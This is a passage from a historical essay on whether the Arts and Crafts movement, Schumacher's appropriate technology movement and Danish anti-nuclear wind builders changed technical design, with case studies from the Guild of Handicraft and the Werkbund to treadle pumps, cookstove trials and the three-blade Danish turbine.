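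The accounts of the Kelmscott Press, the printing business he started in 1891, suggest that profit was not what kept the best handwork out of reach. Its edition of Chaucer sold for £20 on paper. Producing 438 copies, 13 of them on vellum, cost £7,217, or more than £16 each on average, and after booksellers took their share the press received £7,596. Without any profit the book would still have cost several weeks of a skilled man's pay. (Most Kelmscott titles were cheaper and earned a healthier margin.)

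### The Guild of Handicraft

Charles Robert Ashbee, a young architect, tried to build a workshop around its makers instead of a star designer. He had been teaching a class on Ruskin at Toynbee Hall, a settlement house in the East End of London, and in 1888 he and his pupils founded the Guild of Handicraft with four members and £50. According to The Victorian Web, the guildsmen taught themselves by trial and error and became known for metalwork and furniture. They left hammer marks on their silver to show that a person had made it. The Guild did use some machinery, and Queen's University Library's *Case three*, an exhibition page, gives this as one reason Morris never warmed to Ashbee.

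In 1902 Ashbee moved the Guild to Chipping Campden, a small town in the Cotswolds. About 150 people moved, including families, and King's College, Cambridge, estimates that they raised the local population by about a tenth. They turned a disused silk mill into workshops, and Ashbee started a craft school, built a swimming pool and staged Elizabethan plays. Sales began to drop in about 1904, according to *C.R. Ashbee and the Guild*, by the local museum, Court Barn. The Guild made losses from 1905 and went into liquidation in late 1907 or 1908, depending on the account.

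The move to Campden caused some of the Guild's difficulties. It was expensive, and the Guild now had to send its goods to London for sale. In London, a guildsman without work could take a job in another shop for a few months, but in Campden the Guild had to keep paying him or lose him.

But competition would have been a problem anywhere. The London store Liberty & Co. sold cheaper silver in a similar style, much of it machine-stamped in Birmingham, with hammer marks added afterwards. Ashbee also complained about amateurs, whom he nicknamed "dear Emily". He reckoned that a young woman living on her parents' money could sell her metalwork for twopence an hour, while a guildsman needed a shilling.

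The underlying problem was that handmade goods were expensive wherever they were made. If a silver dish takes a skilled man two days, it has to sell for at least two days of his wages plus the price of the silver, and other workers on similar wages will seldom buy one. Machines lowered prices by reducing the hours of work, whereas the movement raised them by wanting craftsmen to take their time and be paid properly for it. Liberty's customers could get most of the look without paying for those hours, and many evidently preferred that.

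Ashbee still defended the guild system in 1908. By 1911, in *Should We Stop Teaching Art*, he was writing that standardisation was a sound principle and necessary to industry, and that a machine product could be beautiful without resembling a hand-made one. The Guild's failure presumably contributed to this change, and his visits to the United States, where he met the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, may have too. The change was smaller than it looks, because his workshops had used some machines all along, but he did give up the idea that handwork set the standard for everything else.

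### From London to the German factory

Wright had reached a similar view ten years earlier. In 1901 he lectured at Hull House, the Chicago settlement house where the local Arts and Crafts society was founded. In the printed version, *The Art and Craft of the Machine* (Wright, 1902), he argued that machines could cut and smooth wood into clean, strong forms that the poor could enjoy as well as the rich, but that manufacturers had produced ugly work by using machines to imitate carving. In a later essay reproduced by Architectural Record, he wrote that Ruskin and Morris had "turned away from the machine", a description that is hardly fair to Morris.

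In his centenary talk *Frank Lloyd Wright at Hull House* (2001), the critic Paul Goldberger called Wright's 1901 lecture there one of the seminal events of twentieth-century architecture. The lecture shows how an admirer of Morris could come to accept the machine, but its influence on Europe is doubtful. German architects mostly discovered Wright through a portfolio of his buildings published in Berlin in 1910 and 1911, after Germany had begun its own experiments.

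The link through Hermann Muthesius is much stronger. Muthesius was an architect whom the Prussian government posted to its London embassy from 1896 to 1903 to report on English building and design. He admired the plain, comfortable houses that Arts and Crafts architects were building, and described them in three volumes, *Das englische Haus* (1904–05). He also saw that the work of English craftsmen was becoming too expensive for ordinary homes. Back in Berlin, as an official in the trade ministry, he promoted workshop training in Prussia's craft schools.

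In a public lecture in 1907, Muthesius attacked German manufacturers for making cheap imitations of historical styles. Their trade association tried to have him dismissed. Some firms sided with him, and that October twelve artists and twelve companies founded the Deutscher Werkbund in Munich, an association to improve German goods by bringing artists, craftsmen and industry together. The quarrel, the split and the founding all happened within a year, so it is fairly clear that Muthesius's campaign caused the Werkbund. But the manufacturers who joined also hoped to sell more abroad, where German goods were known as cheap and shoddy.

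In 1907, the electrical company AEG hired Peter Behrens, a painter turned architect and one of the Werkbund's founders, as its artistic adviser. He designed its lamps, fans, catalogues, lettering and factory buildings. His electric kettles of 1909 combined a few body shapes with interchangeable parts and a choice of metals and finishes, so that AEG could offer dozens of models cheaply. For one of the finishes, AEG used machines to reproduce the hammer marks that Ashbee's guildsmen had left as evidence of handwork.

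Behrens's redesign of AEG's kettles was a real, datable change in technical design, but it did not change how AEG's workers spent their day. They did the same divided, repetitive work whether the kettle was plain or ornate, while Behrens did all the inventing. Some of the Werkbund's founders, notably the politician Friedrich Naumann, did care about pleasure in work, but they expected workers to find it in the quality of the product, whereas Ruskin had wanted them to find it in making decisions. Hess found a similar pattern of takeover and redesign in later movements.

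The Werkbund's members argued over standard types at their Cologne congress in July 1914. Muthesius put forward ten theses, arguing chiefly that architecture and design should settle on typical forms. Only then, he believed, could a generally good taste develop and German goods make an impression abroad. Henry van de Velde, a Belgian designer who ran the school of arts and crafts in Weimar, answered with ten theses of his own. He wrote that an artist would never willingly submit to a type and that nothing good had ever come from designing with exports in mind. Several younger architects, including Walter Gropius, backed van de Velde. Muthesius withdrew his theses to prevent a split, weeks before Germany went to war.

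Everyone in the dispute accepted factory production. They disagreed about whether individual artists or some wider agreement should determine the form of a product, and nobody proposed that factory workers should. The Werkbund did not settle the question in practice. Germany's national standards committee, founded in 1917, grew out of the need to make weapons with interchangeable parts.

Gropius took over in Weimar in 1919 and merged van de Velde's former school with the art academy to form the Bauhaus. In his founding manifesto, he called on architects, painters and sculptors to return to the crafts, and students learned in workshops as apprentices and journeymen. This approach was close to Morris's, and closer still to Ashbee's. By 1923 Gropius had changed the school's slogan to "art and technology, a new unity". Wilhelm Wagenfeld, who designed a glass and metal table lamp there in 1924,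 recalled that dealers at the Leipzig trade fair laughed at the school's products because they looked like cheap machine-made goods but were expensive handwork. AEG had earlier done the reverse, selling machine-made goods that looked handmade.

### Pevsner's line from Morris to Gropius

The best-known version of this history is *Pioneers of the Modern Movement: From William Morris to Walter Gropius* (1936) by Nikolaus Pevsner, a German art historian who had emigrated to England. Pevsner wrote that Morris laid the foundation of a modern style and Gropius completed it. He named nineteenth-century engineering and Art Nouveau as the style's other sources.

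The personal connections are well documented. Van de Velde credited Ruskin and Morris with his turn from painting to design. Ashbee's Guild made furniture for the Grand Duke of Hesse's palace at Darmstadt in the late 1890s, and in 1899 Behrens joined the artists' colony that the Grand Duke had founded there. Gropius worked in Behrens's office and in the 1920s named Ruskin and Morris among his predecessors. Gropius's claim is weaker evidence, since the head of a controversial school has good reason to claim distinguished predecessors.

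Later historians have objected mostly to what Pevsner's line from Morris to modernism leaves out. Reyner Banham's *Theory and Design in the First Machine Age* (1960) gave much more weight to the Italian Futurists, who loved machines for their speed and violence, and to the rational planning taught in French academies. David Watkin's *Morality and Architecture* (1977) argued that Pevsner treated one style as the destined outcome of history and judged earlier designers by how far they had anticipated it. Both objections seem right, and Morris himself did not set out to found a style of steel, glass and bare walls.

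Saler argues in *The Avant-Garde in Interwar England* that the movement kept adapting between the wars, as what he calls "medieval modernism". Other historians had wrongly assumed that it stayed stuck in the past. His main case is the London Underground. Edward Johnston, a calligrapher who had taught at Lethaby's Central School of Arts and Crafts, designed the Underground's lettering in 1916, for example, and printers and sign makers have reproduced it ever since.

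None of this shows that plain, well-made factory goods depended on Ruskin or Morris. The Viennese firm Thonet introduced its café chair No. 14 in 1859, two years before Morris and his partners started their firm. The chair had six pieces of wood, ten screws, two nuts and no ornament, and it sold in the tens of millions. The need to keep costs low was enough to produce that design. Electrical goods had no traditional form to imitate, and AEG had commercial reasons to want a recognisable look. The movement probably had more effect on who designed such goods. It helped to persuade manufacturers that artists should design everyday products such as kettles, and it gave art schools workshops in which to train those artists. Without the movement, simple goods would still have appeared, but perhaps later in furniture and textiles, where buyers were used to ornament, and with less attention to how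 they looked.

### Labour law and old buildings

No labour law seems to trace back to the movement. Ruskin relied on the consciences of buyers, and Morris opposed parliamentary socialism for most of the 1880s because he expected small reforms to prop up the system he wanted to replace. The closest candidate is the Trade Boards Act of 1909, which set minimum wages in four badly paid British trades. Its supporters held an exhibition of sweated goods in 1906 to show shoppers how the makers lived, an appeal similar to Ruskin's. But trade unionists, Liberal politicians and the National Anti-Sweating League got the Act passed. An indirect influence is more plausible. When a magazine asked the new Labour MPs in 1906 which books had shaped them, Ruskin was among the authors they named most often, though their answers don't show whether reading him changed how they voted.

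Morris had far more success with protecting old buildings. Victorian architects "restored" medieval churches by scraping off old plaster and replacing later additions with guesses at the original. Ruskin had condemned the practice in 1849. In March 1877, alarmed by plans for Tewkesbury Abbey, Morris wrote to the *Athenaeum* magazine to propose a society to oppose such restorations, and later that month he helped found the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings. In its manifesto, the society asked owners to "stave off decay by daily care" and to leave the work of every period in place. Morris accepted a loss of business for his own firm, which largely stopped supplying new windows for medieval churches.

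The society did not save Tewkesbury from restoration, and it deserves only part of the credit for its successes. In 1879 it campaigned against the rebuilding of the west front of St Mark's in Venice, and the work stopped, but Venetian critics had been opposing the project before Morris joined them. The society also did not originate Britain's first law on ancient monuments, which passed in 1882. The banker and MP John Lubbock had introduced his first bill in 1873, and the Act covered mainly prehistoric sites, not churches. The society's influence is clearest in how buildings were repaired. Its architects inspected individual buildings, told owners how to mend a wall without rebuilding it, and trained others to do the same. Careful repair eventually became the normal approach in Britain, and councils in England must now notify the society when someone applies to demolish all or part of a listed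 building.

Part of the difference was what each campaign required people to give up. A vicar who patched an old tower instead of rebuilding it often saved money, and he had no commercial rivals. A manufacturer who let his workers slow down and invent things had to charge more than his competitors. Ashbee's Guild, which worked this way, lasted about twenty years.

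## The appropriate technology movement in poor countries and the United States

Ananda Coomaraswamy, a Ceylon-born scholar of Asian art, lived near Ashbee's Guild in its last years. In 1912 he wrote that a carpet loom is a tool, because it holds the threads while the weaver's fingers do the work, but a power loom is a machine, because it does the human part of the work. The economist E. F. Schumacher quoted the distinction with approval in *Small is Beautiful* (1973).

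Schumacher's book became the best-known text of the appropriate technology movement, which promoted small, cheap, locally repairable technology chosen to fit a community's needs. It offered people alternative tools and mostly left existing machines alone. The movement led to the design of some new devices, and by 1980 it had offices and grants from the American government. Few of the devices came into wide use, and much of the American funding ended after the 1980 election.

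### Schumacher and the cost of a workplace

Schumacher worked out his ideas while he was an economist at the National Coal Board, the state company that ran Britain's mines, from 1950 to 1970. *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’* (Leonard, 2022) describes how he helped plan pit closures and defended the machines replacing the miner's pickaxe. In his spare time he studied Buddhism and grew vegetables without chemicals. He gave a lecture about the "double life" of an economist who no longer believed in productivity.

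In 1955 Schumacher spent three months in Burma assessing a development plan that American consultants had drawn up, and came to think it would destroy the society it was meant to help. In 1962 he toured Indian workshops and factories for six weeks as an adviser to the government's Planning Commission. By then he had read Gandhi, who had urged Indians to spin their own cloth instead of buying it from mills. As Varma explains in *E. F. Schumacher*, he shared Gandhi's fear that Western machinery would push villagers out of work without giving them jobs in the cities. But he thought traditional tools produced too little to lift anyone out of poverty. He wanted something in between, which he called intermediate technology.

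Schumacher compared technologies by the cost of equipping one worker. He called traditional village tools a $1 technology and modern industry a $1,000 technology, and proposed developing a $100 technology. These figures were symbolic, but his argument about savings used real proportions. In rich countries, equipment for one job cost roughly a worker's annual income, so someone who saved a month's pay each year could buy it in twelve years. In a poor country that imported the equipment, it might cost ten years' income, and saving for it at the same rate would take 120 years. A $1,000 technology could not spread through a poor district by people copying their neighbours, because hardly anyone could afford it.

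A government with $1 million to invest could equip 1,000 people at $1,000 each or 10,000 people at $100 each.

Economists objected that this counted jobs and ignored output. At a Cambridge conference in 1964, Nicholas Kaldor, who had worked with Schumacher during the war, accused him of wasting capital on goods that could not compete. If the worker with $1,000 of equipment produces twenty times as much as the worker with $100, the million dollars yields twice as much output in the modern factory, even though the factory employs a tenth as many people. Many of the Indian and African delegates also wanted the most advanced technology they could get.

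Schumacher accepted that total output might sometimes be smaller at first, but he argued that it would catch up, because people take an interest in making their work more productive only once they have work. He may be right, but that depends on what each device produces and whether anyone will buy it, neither of which can be inferred from the cost of a workplace.

### The Intermediate Technology Development Group and the aid agencies

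In the mid-1960s Schumacher and about twenty volunteers founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG) in London. In 1965 he asked whether the group could pay him enough to leave the Coal Board, but it had too little money.

The group's first large project was *Tools for Progress* (1967), a catalogue of existing equipment, including rice hullers, hand-powered looms and animal-drawn ploughs, with a British supplier for each item. Leonard notes that it even carried advertisements for artificial fertiliser and for greenhouse smoke bombs containing DDT. Enquiries from abroad led the group to set up panels of volunteer experts on building, water, farming and health.

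The group also had new machines designed. Schumacher's favourite example was a small plant for making egg cartons. According to *An Introduction to AT* (Greene, 1978), the machines on the market made far more cartons than most rural areas could use. The movement plainly changed technical design in this case, since no manufacturer had thought a machine of that size worth making.

Aid agencies took up the argument in the 1970s. According to Akubue's *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries*, the US Agency for International Development told Congress in 1976 that the high cost of modern technology had helped to create small, well-paid enclaves in otherwise stagnant economies. Schumacher had been saying much the same since 1961. Congress had authorised up to $20 million over three years for work on appropriate technology, a small sum beside an American aid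 budget of several billion dollars a year. The agency used some of the authorised money to set up a non-profit organisation, Appropriate Technology International.

Several of these bodies did not last. Polak (2010) reports in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I* that the German and Dutch organisations, GATE and TOOL, stopped operating after donors lost patience with how little they had achieved. Appropriate Technology International lost its funding from Congress and shrank. In South America, according to *Technology For Autonomy And Resistance*, the movement had trouble finding money, and scientific institutions took little interest in it. ITDG did much better. Renamed Practical Action in 2005, it still works in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

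### Federal grants in the United States

Americans applied the idea to their own country after the oil embargo of 1973–74. The federal government was paying to insulate poor people's homes, but the local agencies doing the work knew little about how to do it. In September 1976 the Community Services Administration, the federal anti-poverty agency, approved a first grant of $3,086,546 for a National Center for Appropriate Technology (NCAT) in Butte, Montana. By its own account, NCAT funded 370 demonstration projects by 1981 and employed more than 100 people. Another NCAT history, *Our History*, reports about 360 grants worth $2.7 million, or about $7,500 each.

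Some of the movement's members were unhappy with the center. The magazine Rain complained that people from the anti-poverty agency dominated the center's board and that local anti-poverty groups got priority for grants.

The Department of Energy ran a second programme, which gave individuals, small firms, local governments and tribes up to $50,000 each. Rain (1978) reported that a pilot in four western states and the Pacific territories drew over a thousand proposals totalling more than $21 million. The programme's budget grew from $3 million in fiscal year 1978 to $12 million in 1981. By the end of fiscal year 1980 the department had made more than 1,500 grants, averaging about $10,000.

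Federal auditors thought the programme worthwhile but badly run. The General Accounting Office's *Ineffective Management of the Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program* (1981) found that some regional offices could not help inventors with technical problems. State panels also chose projects using criteria of their own. In one state, the panel left 22 of the projects that ranked highest on the department's criteria, including the top one, off its list of 38. Hardly anyone shared results systematically, although sharing them could work well. For example, Arizona State University used an $11,100 grant to develop workshops where people built their own solar water heaters, and another federal programme then spent $600,000 running them.

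Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, dates the movement's end to the evening of 4 November 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the presidency. The cuts that followed support that date. The new administration requested no money for the energy grants, and Congress provided only enough to monitor existing projects and publish results. The Community Services Administration closed in 1981, and NCAT's staff fell from over 100 to five. California's Office of Appropriate Technology, which Governor Jerry Brown had created, closed after a Republican succeeded him.

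Cheaper oil can't explain cuts this early, because prices were still high in 1981 and did not collapse until 1986. Political support failed first, and the auditors' report came too late to have caused it.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Appropriate Technology Movement in the United States, 1965–1985* (1993), the historian Carroll Pursell offers a broader explanation. He argues that the movement threatened powerful interests, including utilities, large-scale farming and the military. It also offended a culture that associated big, aggressive technology with masculinity and saw gentle, small-scale technology as feminine. He sees Reagan's election as part of that culture reasserting itself. His argument helps to explain why officials found the programmes so easy to ridicule, but it is harder to test than the budget figures. The Department of Energy's programme was also not yet much of a threat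 to the utilities, having spent some $16 million on grants.

The center in Butte survived by changing its work. In 1983 the Department of Energy hired it to evaluate 2,200 final reports from the grants. It later ran a telephone advice service that answered over 80,000 requests in ten years, and since 1987 it has advised farmers on using fewer chemicals and conserving soil. By its twenty-fifth anniversary NCAT had 70 staff. Its histories give the numbers of grants, publications and calls, which show that people wanted advice, but they don't give the number of people who built a solar heater or kept one running.

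### The treadle pump

Better counts exist for some devices meant for poor countries. The movement's greatest success among them was probably the treadle pump, which Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer working for a Lutheran aid project in Bangladesh, developed around 1980. The farmer stands on two bamboo poles and steps up and down, working a pair of pistons that suck water from a shallow well. The pump lets a family irrigate a small plot in the dry season without buying an engine or fuel.

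International Development Enterprises (IDE), founded by the Canadian psychiatrist Paul Polak, began marketing the pump in the mid-1980s. It encouraged local workshops to make pumps, shops to sell them and village drillers to install them. A caption to Polak's essay gives the retail price as $25, including the well, and sales as more than 2.5 million. The sales figure is IDE's own, and it doesn't show how many pumps were in use.

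The pump also seems to have paid for itself quickly. Shah and colleagues estimated in *Pedal Pump and the Poor* (2000) that it raised a user's net income by about $100 a year on average. Farmers chose whether to buy one, so some of the gain may reflect differences between buyers and other farmers. But even if the pump caused only a quarter of the estimated gain, a family would recover a $25 outlay within a year.

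### Village handpumps

Handpumps for drinking water reached even more people, by a different route. In the early 1970s, many Indian villages had cast-iron pumps copied from models built for single farming families in Europe and North America. They broke because whole villages used them all day, and surveys in the mid-1970s found about three-quarters of them out of order.

Engineers from UNICEF, the Indian government and a state-owned manufacturer then developed a tougher steel pump, the India Mark II, from one that mission workshops in Maharashtra had been making. By the early 1990s India had well over a million of them. Governments and aid agencies bought nearly all the pumps, and villagers used them for free.

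The Mark II held up under heavy use, but replacing its worn parts took a trained crew with special tools. In the 1980s engineers on a United Nations and World Bank project developed the Afridev, which villagers could take apart with a single spanner. Even so, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Functionality of Handpump Water Supplies*, estimated that about one handpump in four in sub-Saharan Africa was not working. Some of those wells were badly sited or drilled. Others stood idle because nobody nearby stocked the parts or collected the money to buy them, which is largely a failure of distribution.

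Schumacher's movement probably doesn't deserve much credit for the Mark II pump. India was already drilling large numbers of village wells after the droughts of the 1960s, and the wells were useless when their pumps broke. UNICEF would have needed a stronger pump even if *Small is Beautiful* had never appeared.

### Improved cookstoves

Improved stoves burn less wood or charcoal than an open fire or a traditional stove, and some have a chimney to carry away the smoke. *One Hundred Million Improved Cookstoves in China* (Smith et al., 1993) reports that the Chinese government's programme distributed about 129 million. The Indian government's programme distributed some 35 million between the early 1980s and 2002, but many of them soon fell out of use.

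*Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Odisha that tested how much such stoves help. The charity Gram Vikas offered mud stoves with chimneys to about 2,600 households in 44 villages. Households paid less than a dollar and contributed mud and labour. A public lottery chose a third of the households in each village to get stoves first and a third to get them last, so later differences between these two groups were unlikely to come from which families wanted a stove.

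In the first year, women who cooked in the households with new stoves breathed in less smoke, but that benefit disappeared over the following years. The trial found no improvement in health and no saving in fuel. Laboratory tests had suggested that the stoves would work, but families also kept using their old stoves, did not clean the chimneys and let the new stoves crack. Most had little reason to do otherwise, since they gathered much of their fuel for free and the new stoves needed more maintenance.

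The Kenyan ceramic jiko did better. In the early 1980s, Kenyan craftsmen and aid workers added a fired-clay lining to the metal charcoal stove that city families already used, an idea they took from Thailand. Small workshops made and sold it without a subsidy. Kammen reported in *Cookstoves for the Developing World* (1995) that more than 700,000 were in use in Kenya. Most buyers lived in towns and paid for their charcoal, so a stove that burned less saved them money every week.

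Part of the difference was in how people got the stoves, but I think the Odisha result was mainly due to design, because the stove needed upkeep that its users had no good reason to provide.

### Whether anyone designed the tools to be sold

Polak blamed the movement's failure on its designers. He wrote that it was led by "well-intentioned tinkerers" when it needed entrepreneurs. As far as he knew, only a handful of its tools had reached more than 10,000 of the people who needed them. He recalled meeting a young engineer who was designing a combined plough, cultivator and cart for African farmers and had no idea what it would cost.

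The history of wheeled toolcarriers supports him. Paul Starkey investigated it in *Perfected Yet Rejected* (1988), which GATE, the German appropriate technology organisation, helped to publish. Over about thirty years, engineers had produced more than 45 designs, and workshops had made about 10,000 toolcarriers. Starkey found that hardly any farmers had used one for several purposes over several years. Farmers had abandoned most of the rest or used them only as carts. Better marketing would not have solved the problem, because the toolcarriers were heavy and expensive, and a farmer who owned a separate plough and cart could use both at once.

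Polak's figure of 10,000 is an impression, and he had an interest in the argument, since his organisation, IDE, sold pumps. His rule doesn't fit every device. A village handpump serves dozens of families, and no single family has much reason to buy one for the rest. Public money got the India Mark II to far more people than a shop could have. The rule works best for things that one household buys and that earn or save it money, like the treadle pump and the jiko. The treadle pump itself came from the kind of aid project Polak criticised, although it took IDE's salesmanship to spread it.

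In 1987 the economists Richard Eckaus and Frances Stewart argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* over whether the movement had a case at all. Eckaus called his article "Appropriate Technology: The Movement Has Only a Few Clothes On", and Stewart replied to it. Eckaus had earlier studied the subject for the US National Academy of Sciences, using what Winner dismissed as the "dry and predictable criteria of 1950s social science", such as growth and output. But growth and output matter to poor people, and they raise an awkward question for the movement, which is why businesses don't buy a small machine without being urged to if it really makes better use of scarce capital.

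Stewart answered that government policy favoured large machines, an argument she developed in *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries*, a book she edited the same year. Big firms got cheap loans, protection from imports and foreign currency at artificially low prices. Suppose a factory borrows $1,000 for a machine at 8%, and a village workshop borrows $100 for a smaller one at 60%. The factory pays $80 a year in interest and the workshop pays $60, so the workshop's higher interest rate removes most of the small machine's cost advantage.

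This is a good reply to the claim that small technology had already failed in the market. But it doesn't explain why farmers rejected the toolcarriers even when donors paid much of the price. The treadle pump sold well without any reform of the banks.

### Whether the movement avoided politics

Winner was more sympathetic to the movement's aims but thought it had no realistic idea of how to achieve them. Many of its American members had given up protest around 1970 and turned to roof gardens and windmills. They assumed that if they built a better device, people would copy it, and that enough solar houses would make nuclear power stations unnecessary. So they produced manuals and demonstration sites, and did little to organise against the companies and agencies that decided how the country got its energy. At a large exhibition in Boston in 1978, Winner found at least a dozen exhibitors of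 wood-burning stoves and almost no political groups apart from some environmental ones.

He also reports that the devices often did not work. Visitors to demonstration sites would hear that the windmill was under repair and the solar collector would be ready next week. Few groups had the time or money to test and improve a design until it was reliable.

Willoughby (1990), in *Technology Choice*, replies that the political critics had confused appropriate technology with particular tools. He defines it as a way of choosing tools to suit their setting, including its politics. He gives the example of biogas digesters in India, which turn dung into cooking gas. Researchers in Bangalore found that where a few landlords owned most of the land, small household digesters widened the gap between landlords and poor peasants. Larger digesters owned jointly by groups of peasants would have helped the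 poor more, so insisting on small devices would have led to the wrong choice.

The example supports Winner as much as Willoughby. Peasants could run a shared digester only if they were organised enough to own and keep control of it, and a better design would not give them that organisation. Willoughby's definition also makes the idea very hard to refute, since any device that fails can be called inappropriate afterwards.

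Winner overstates his case in one respect. The American groups did get public money, and NCAT existed partly because one of its founders had persuaded Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana to back it. But the groups lacked a constituency that would fight for the money once sympathetic officials had left. Greene guessed in 1978, from an informal survey, that nine in ten people had never heard of appropriate technology. Farmers, builders or unions whose income depended on the programmes might have defended them in 1981, but grants averaging $10,000 to scattered inventors had not created such a group. Denmark's home-made wind turbines, by contrast, soon had manufacturers and thousands of owners supporting them.

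## Danish wind turbines and the movement against nuclear power

Almost every large wind turbine today has three blades that turn on the windward side of its tower. The layout spread from small Danish machines of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which opponents of nuclear power helped to design, build and buy. Those opponents have a better claim than Schumacher's followers, or perhaps anyone else, to have changed a design that became standard. But an engineer working with a power company had devised the layout twenty years earlier.

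### The Gedser turbine and its rivals

In the 1950s imported fuel was becoming expensive for Danish power companies, and the engineer Johannes Juul persuaded one of them, SEAS, to try wind. His 200-kilowatt (kW) turbine at Gedser, on Denmark's southern tip, started up in 1957. It had three rigid blades, braced with struts and stays, on a rotor 24 metres across. A generator tied to the grid held the rotor at a nearly constant speed. In a strong wind the air stopped flowing smoothly over the blades and they lost lift, which limited the power without changing the blades' angle. If the generator stopped holding the rotor back, the rotor could spin until it broke apart, so Juul designed the blade tips to turn sideways and act as brakes.

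In an article quoted in Hudson's *(Wind) Power to the People*, J. Hoffman writes that wind power lost its backing just as engineers were ready to build larger machines, because nuclear power had become a serious alternative.

The German engineer Ulrich Hütter, who had designed sailplanes, gave his turbines two light blades that turned fast on the downwind side of the tower. They needed less material than Juul's, but each blade passed through the disturbed air behind the tower on every turn, which could make noise and strain the blade.

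After the oil embargo of 1973, the American, German and Swedish governments paid large engineering firms, many of them in aerospace, to build very big turbines, mostly with two blades. The Danish government also wanted big turbines, but its pair at Nibe had three upwind blades, like Juul's. Gipe and Möllerström (2022), in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*, list how long such machines ran. The table includes one that a school built without the state's wind programme:

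| Turbine | Builder or sponsor | Rotor diameter | Power | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1 | US government | 61 m | 2,000 kW | None recorded |
| Growian | German government | 100 m | 3,000 kW | 420 |
| Mod-2 (California) | US programme design, bought by a utility | 91 m | 2,500 kW | 8,658 |
| Nibe A | Danish government | 40 m | 630 kW | 8,414 |
| Nibe B | Danish government | 40 m | 630 kW | 29,400 |
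| Tvind | Tvind school, Denmark | 54 m | 1,000 kW | 103,000 |

Comparing total hours favours the Tvind turbine because it has had decades to accumulate them. But the owners of several of the others scrapped them because they kept breaking down. The Californian Mod-2 was fit to run only 37% of the time, while a commercial turbine needs to be fit to run more than 98% of the time.

Money doesn't explain the difference. Sovacool and Sawin (2010) report in *Creating Technological Momentum* that the American government spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind research between 1975 and 1988. The historian Matthias Heymann puts German spending at about five times Denmark's. The American total was around $486 million between 1974 and 1992, three-quarters of it for large turbines. Together with the twenty-to-one ratio, that total suggests that Denmark spent something like $20 million.

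### Opponents of nuclear power

Danish utilities had been preparing for nuclear power since the 1950s, and its supporters presented it as the natural response to the oil crisis. In *How disruptive is wind power?*, Karnøe (2012) recalls that the director of the utilities' association told the public they could discuss nuclear power as much as they liked, but they would get it. Meanwhile, Sweden was building a nuclear plant at Barsebäck, 20 kilometres from Copenhagen.

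Opponents of nuclear power founded the Organisation for Information about Nuclear Power (OOA) in 1974. Two years later, it collected 168,498 signatures in six weeks (Olesen, Pedersen and Bendsen 2025, *Danmark har klaret sig fint i 40 år uden atomkraft*). Some politicians already linked opposition to reactors with support for wind power. In the 1975–76 parliamentary session, Wilhjelm presented a motion from the Left Socialists for an energy policy with more wind power and no nuclear power (*Skriftlig fremsættelse af forslag*).

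The people who built turbines had more varied motives. Christian Riisager, a carpenter, wanted to cut his electricity bill and, in Karnøe's account, had a rather romantic attachment to the wind. In the mid-1970s he connected a home-made turbine to the grid without asking anyone and watched his meter run backwards, though Gipe and Möllerström warn that this story may be apocryphal. The utilities then wrote guidelines that let small turbines connect and paid their owners a modest price. Riisager started selling 22 kW turbines in 1976, with struts and stays like those at Gedser. By 1979 he had made three-quarters of the 24 turbines operating in Denmark. Riisager, who first brought the Gedser design back to the market, does not seem to have been an anti-nuclear campaigner, although some of his customers may have been.

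Between 1975 and 1978, students, teachers and volunteers at the Tvind school in western Jutland built what was then the world's largest wind turbine, to show the government that Denmark didn't need reactors. They used a ship's propeller shaft, a gearbox from a Swedish copper mine and a generator from a paper mill. The turbine cost 6.5 million kroner, compared with 75 million for the state-backed one that the utility Elsam later built at Tjæreborg, which had only a slightly wider rotor.

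Tvind, the best-known monument to the Danish anti-nuclear movement, differed from Gedser in having its rotor downwind of the tower and blades that changed their angle. Its lasting contribution was the way the blades were attached. A long blade without struts puts great strain on its root, where it meets the hub. Hütter, a German aircraft designer, had solved this by running continuous strands of fibreglass down the blade and looping them around the bolts. Members of the Tvind team went to Stuttgart to learn the method. Tvindkraft's *A trailblazing windmill*, the project's own account, says that Helge Petersen of Risø, the national nuclear research station, designed the shape of the blades in his spare time.

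The team also built a small turbine with 4.5-metre blades, and lent out the moulds so that other people could make their own.

### From a shared mould to Vestas and Bonus

Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young entrepreneur, acquired the small mould and in 1977 began selling blades under the name Økær. Until then, experimenters had to make their own blades, the hardest part of the machine. In 1978 NIVE, a group of activists, engineers and millwrights in north-west Jutland, put longer Økær blades on a 22 kW turbine. They placed the rotor upwind, used a motor to turn it into the wind, and bought ordinary generators, gearboxes and brakes. The turbine combined Juul's layout with Tvind's blade root and had no struts.

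It lacked Juul's brake. In the autumn of 1978 two turbines with Økær blades spun out of control and destroyed themselves. One of them belonged to the machinist Karl Erik Jørgensen, who had built it with a young designer, Henrik Stiesdal. Grove-Nielsen stopped production, and the three of them went back to Juul's idea of turning the blade tips. In their version, a spring held each tip in place. If the rotor sped up too much, centrifugal force threw the tip outwards along a grooved shaft, which twisted it side-on to the air. Grove-Nielsen was supplying blades with the new tips by that winter.

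Turbine owners formed an association in 1978. From 1979 the association collected data on the maker and monthly output of every turbine in Denmark (Heymann and Nielsen, 2013, *Hybridization of Electric Utility Regimes*), and its magazine reported breakdowns. Farmers could therefore find out which models failed before buying one, which made it hard for manufacturers to hide a bad design.

Also in 1978, the government opened a test station for small turbines at Risø. Buyers could get a state subsidy only for a model that the station had approved, so every manufacturer had to bring its machine there. Graversen's *From tendencies to genuine innovation policy* describes how the station's engineers learned from each firm's mistakes and solutions, and how this knowledge then helped the firm's competitors. The rule also kept foreign-made turbines out of the Danish market at first.

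Jørgensen and Stiesdal's firm sold its design to Vestas, a maker of farm equipment and truck cranes. According to Gipe, in *Henning Holst's Short History of the Danish Wind Industry*, Vestas had been working on vertical-axis turbines, which look like giant egg-beaters. In 1981 Vestas released a redesigned 55 kW machine with a 15-metre rotor, and went on to sell thousands of these and later versions. Bonus, an offshoot of an irrigation-equipment company, installed a similar turbine the same year. Stiesdal later became Bonus's technical director.

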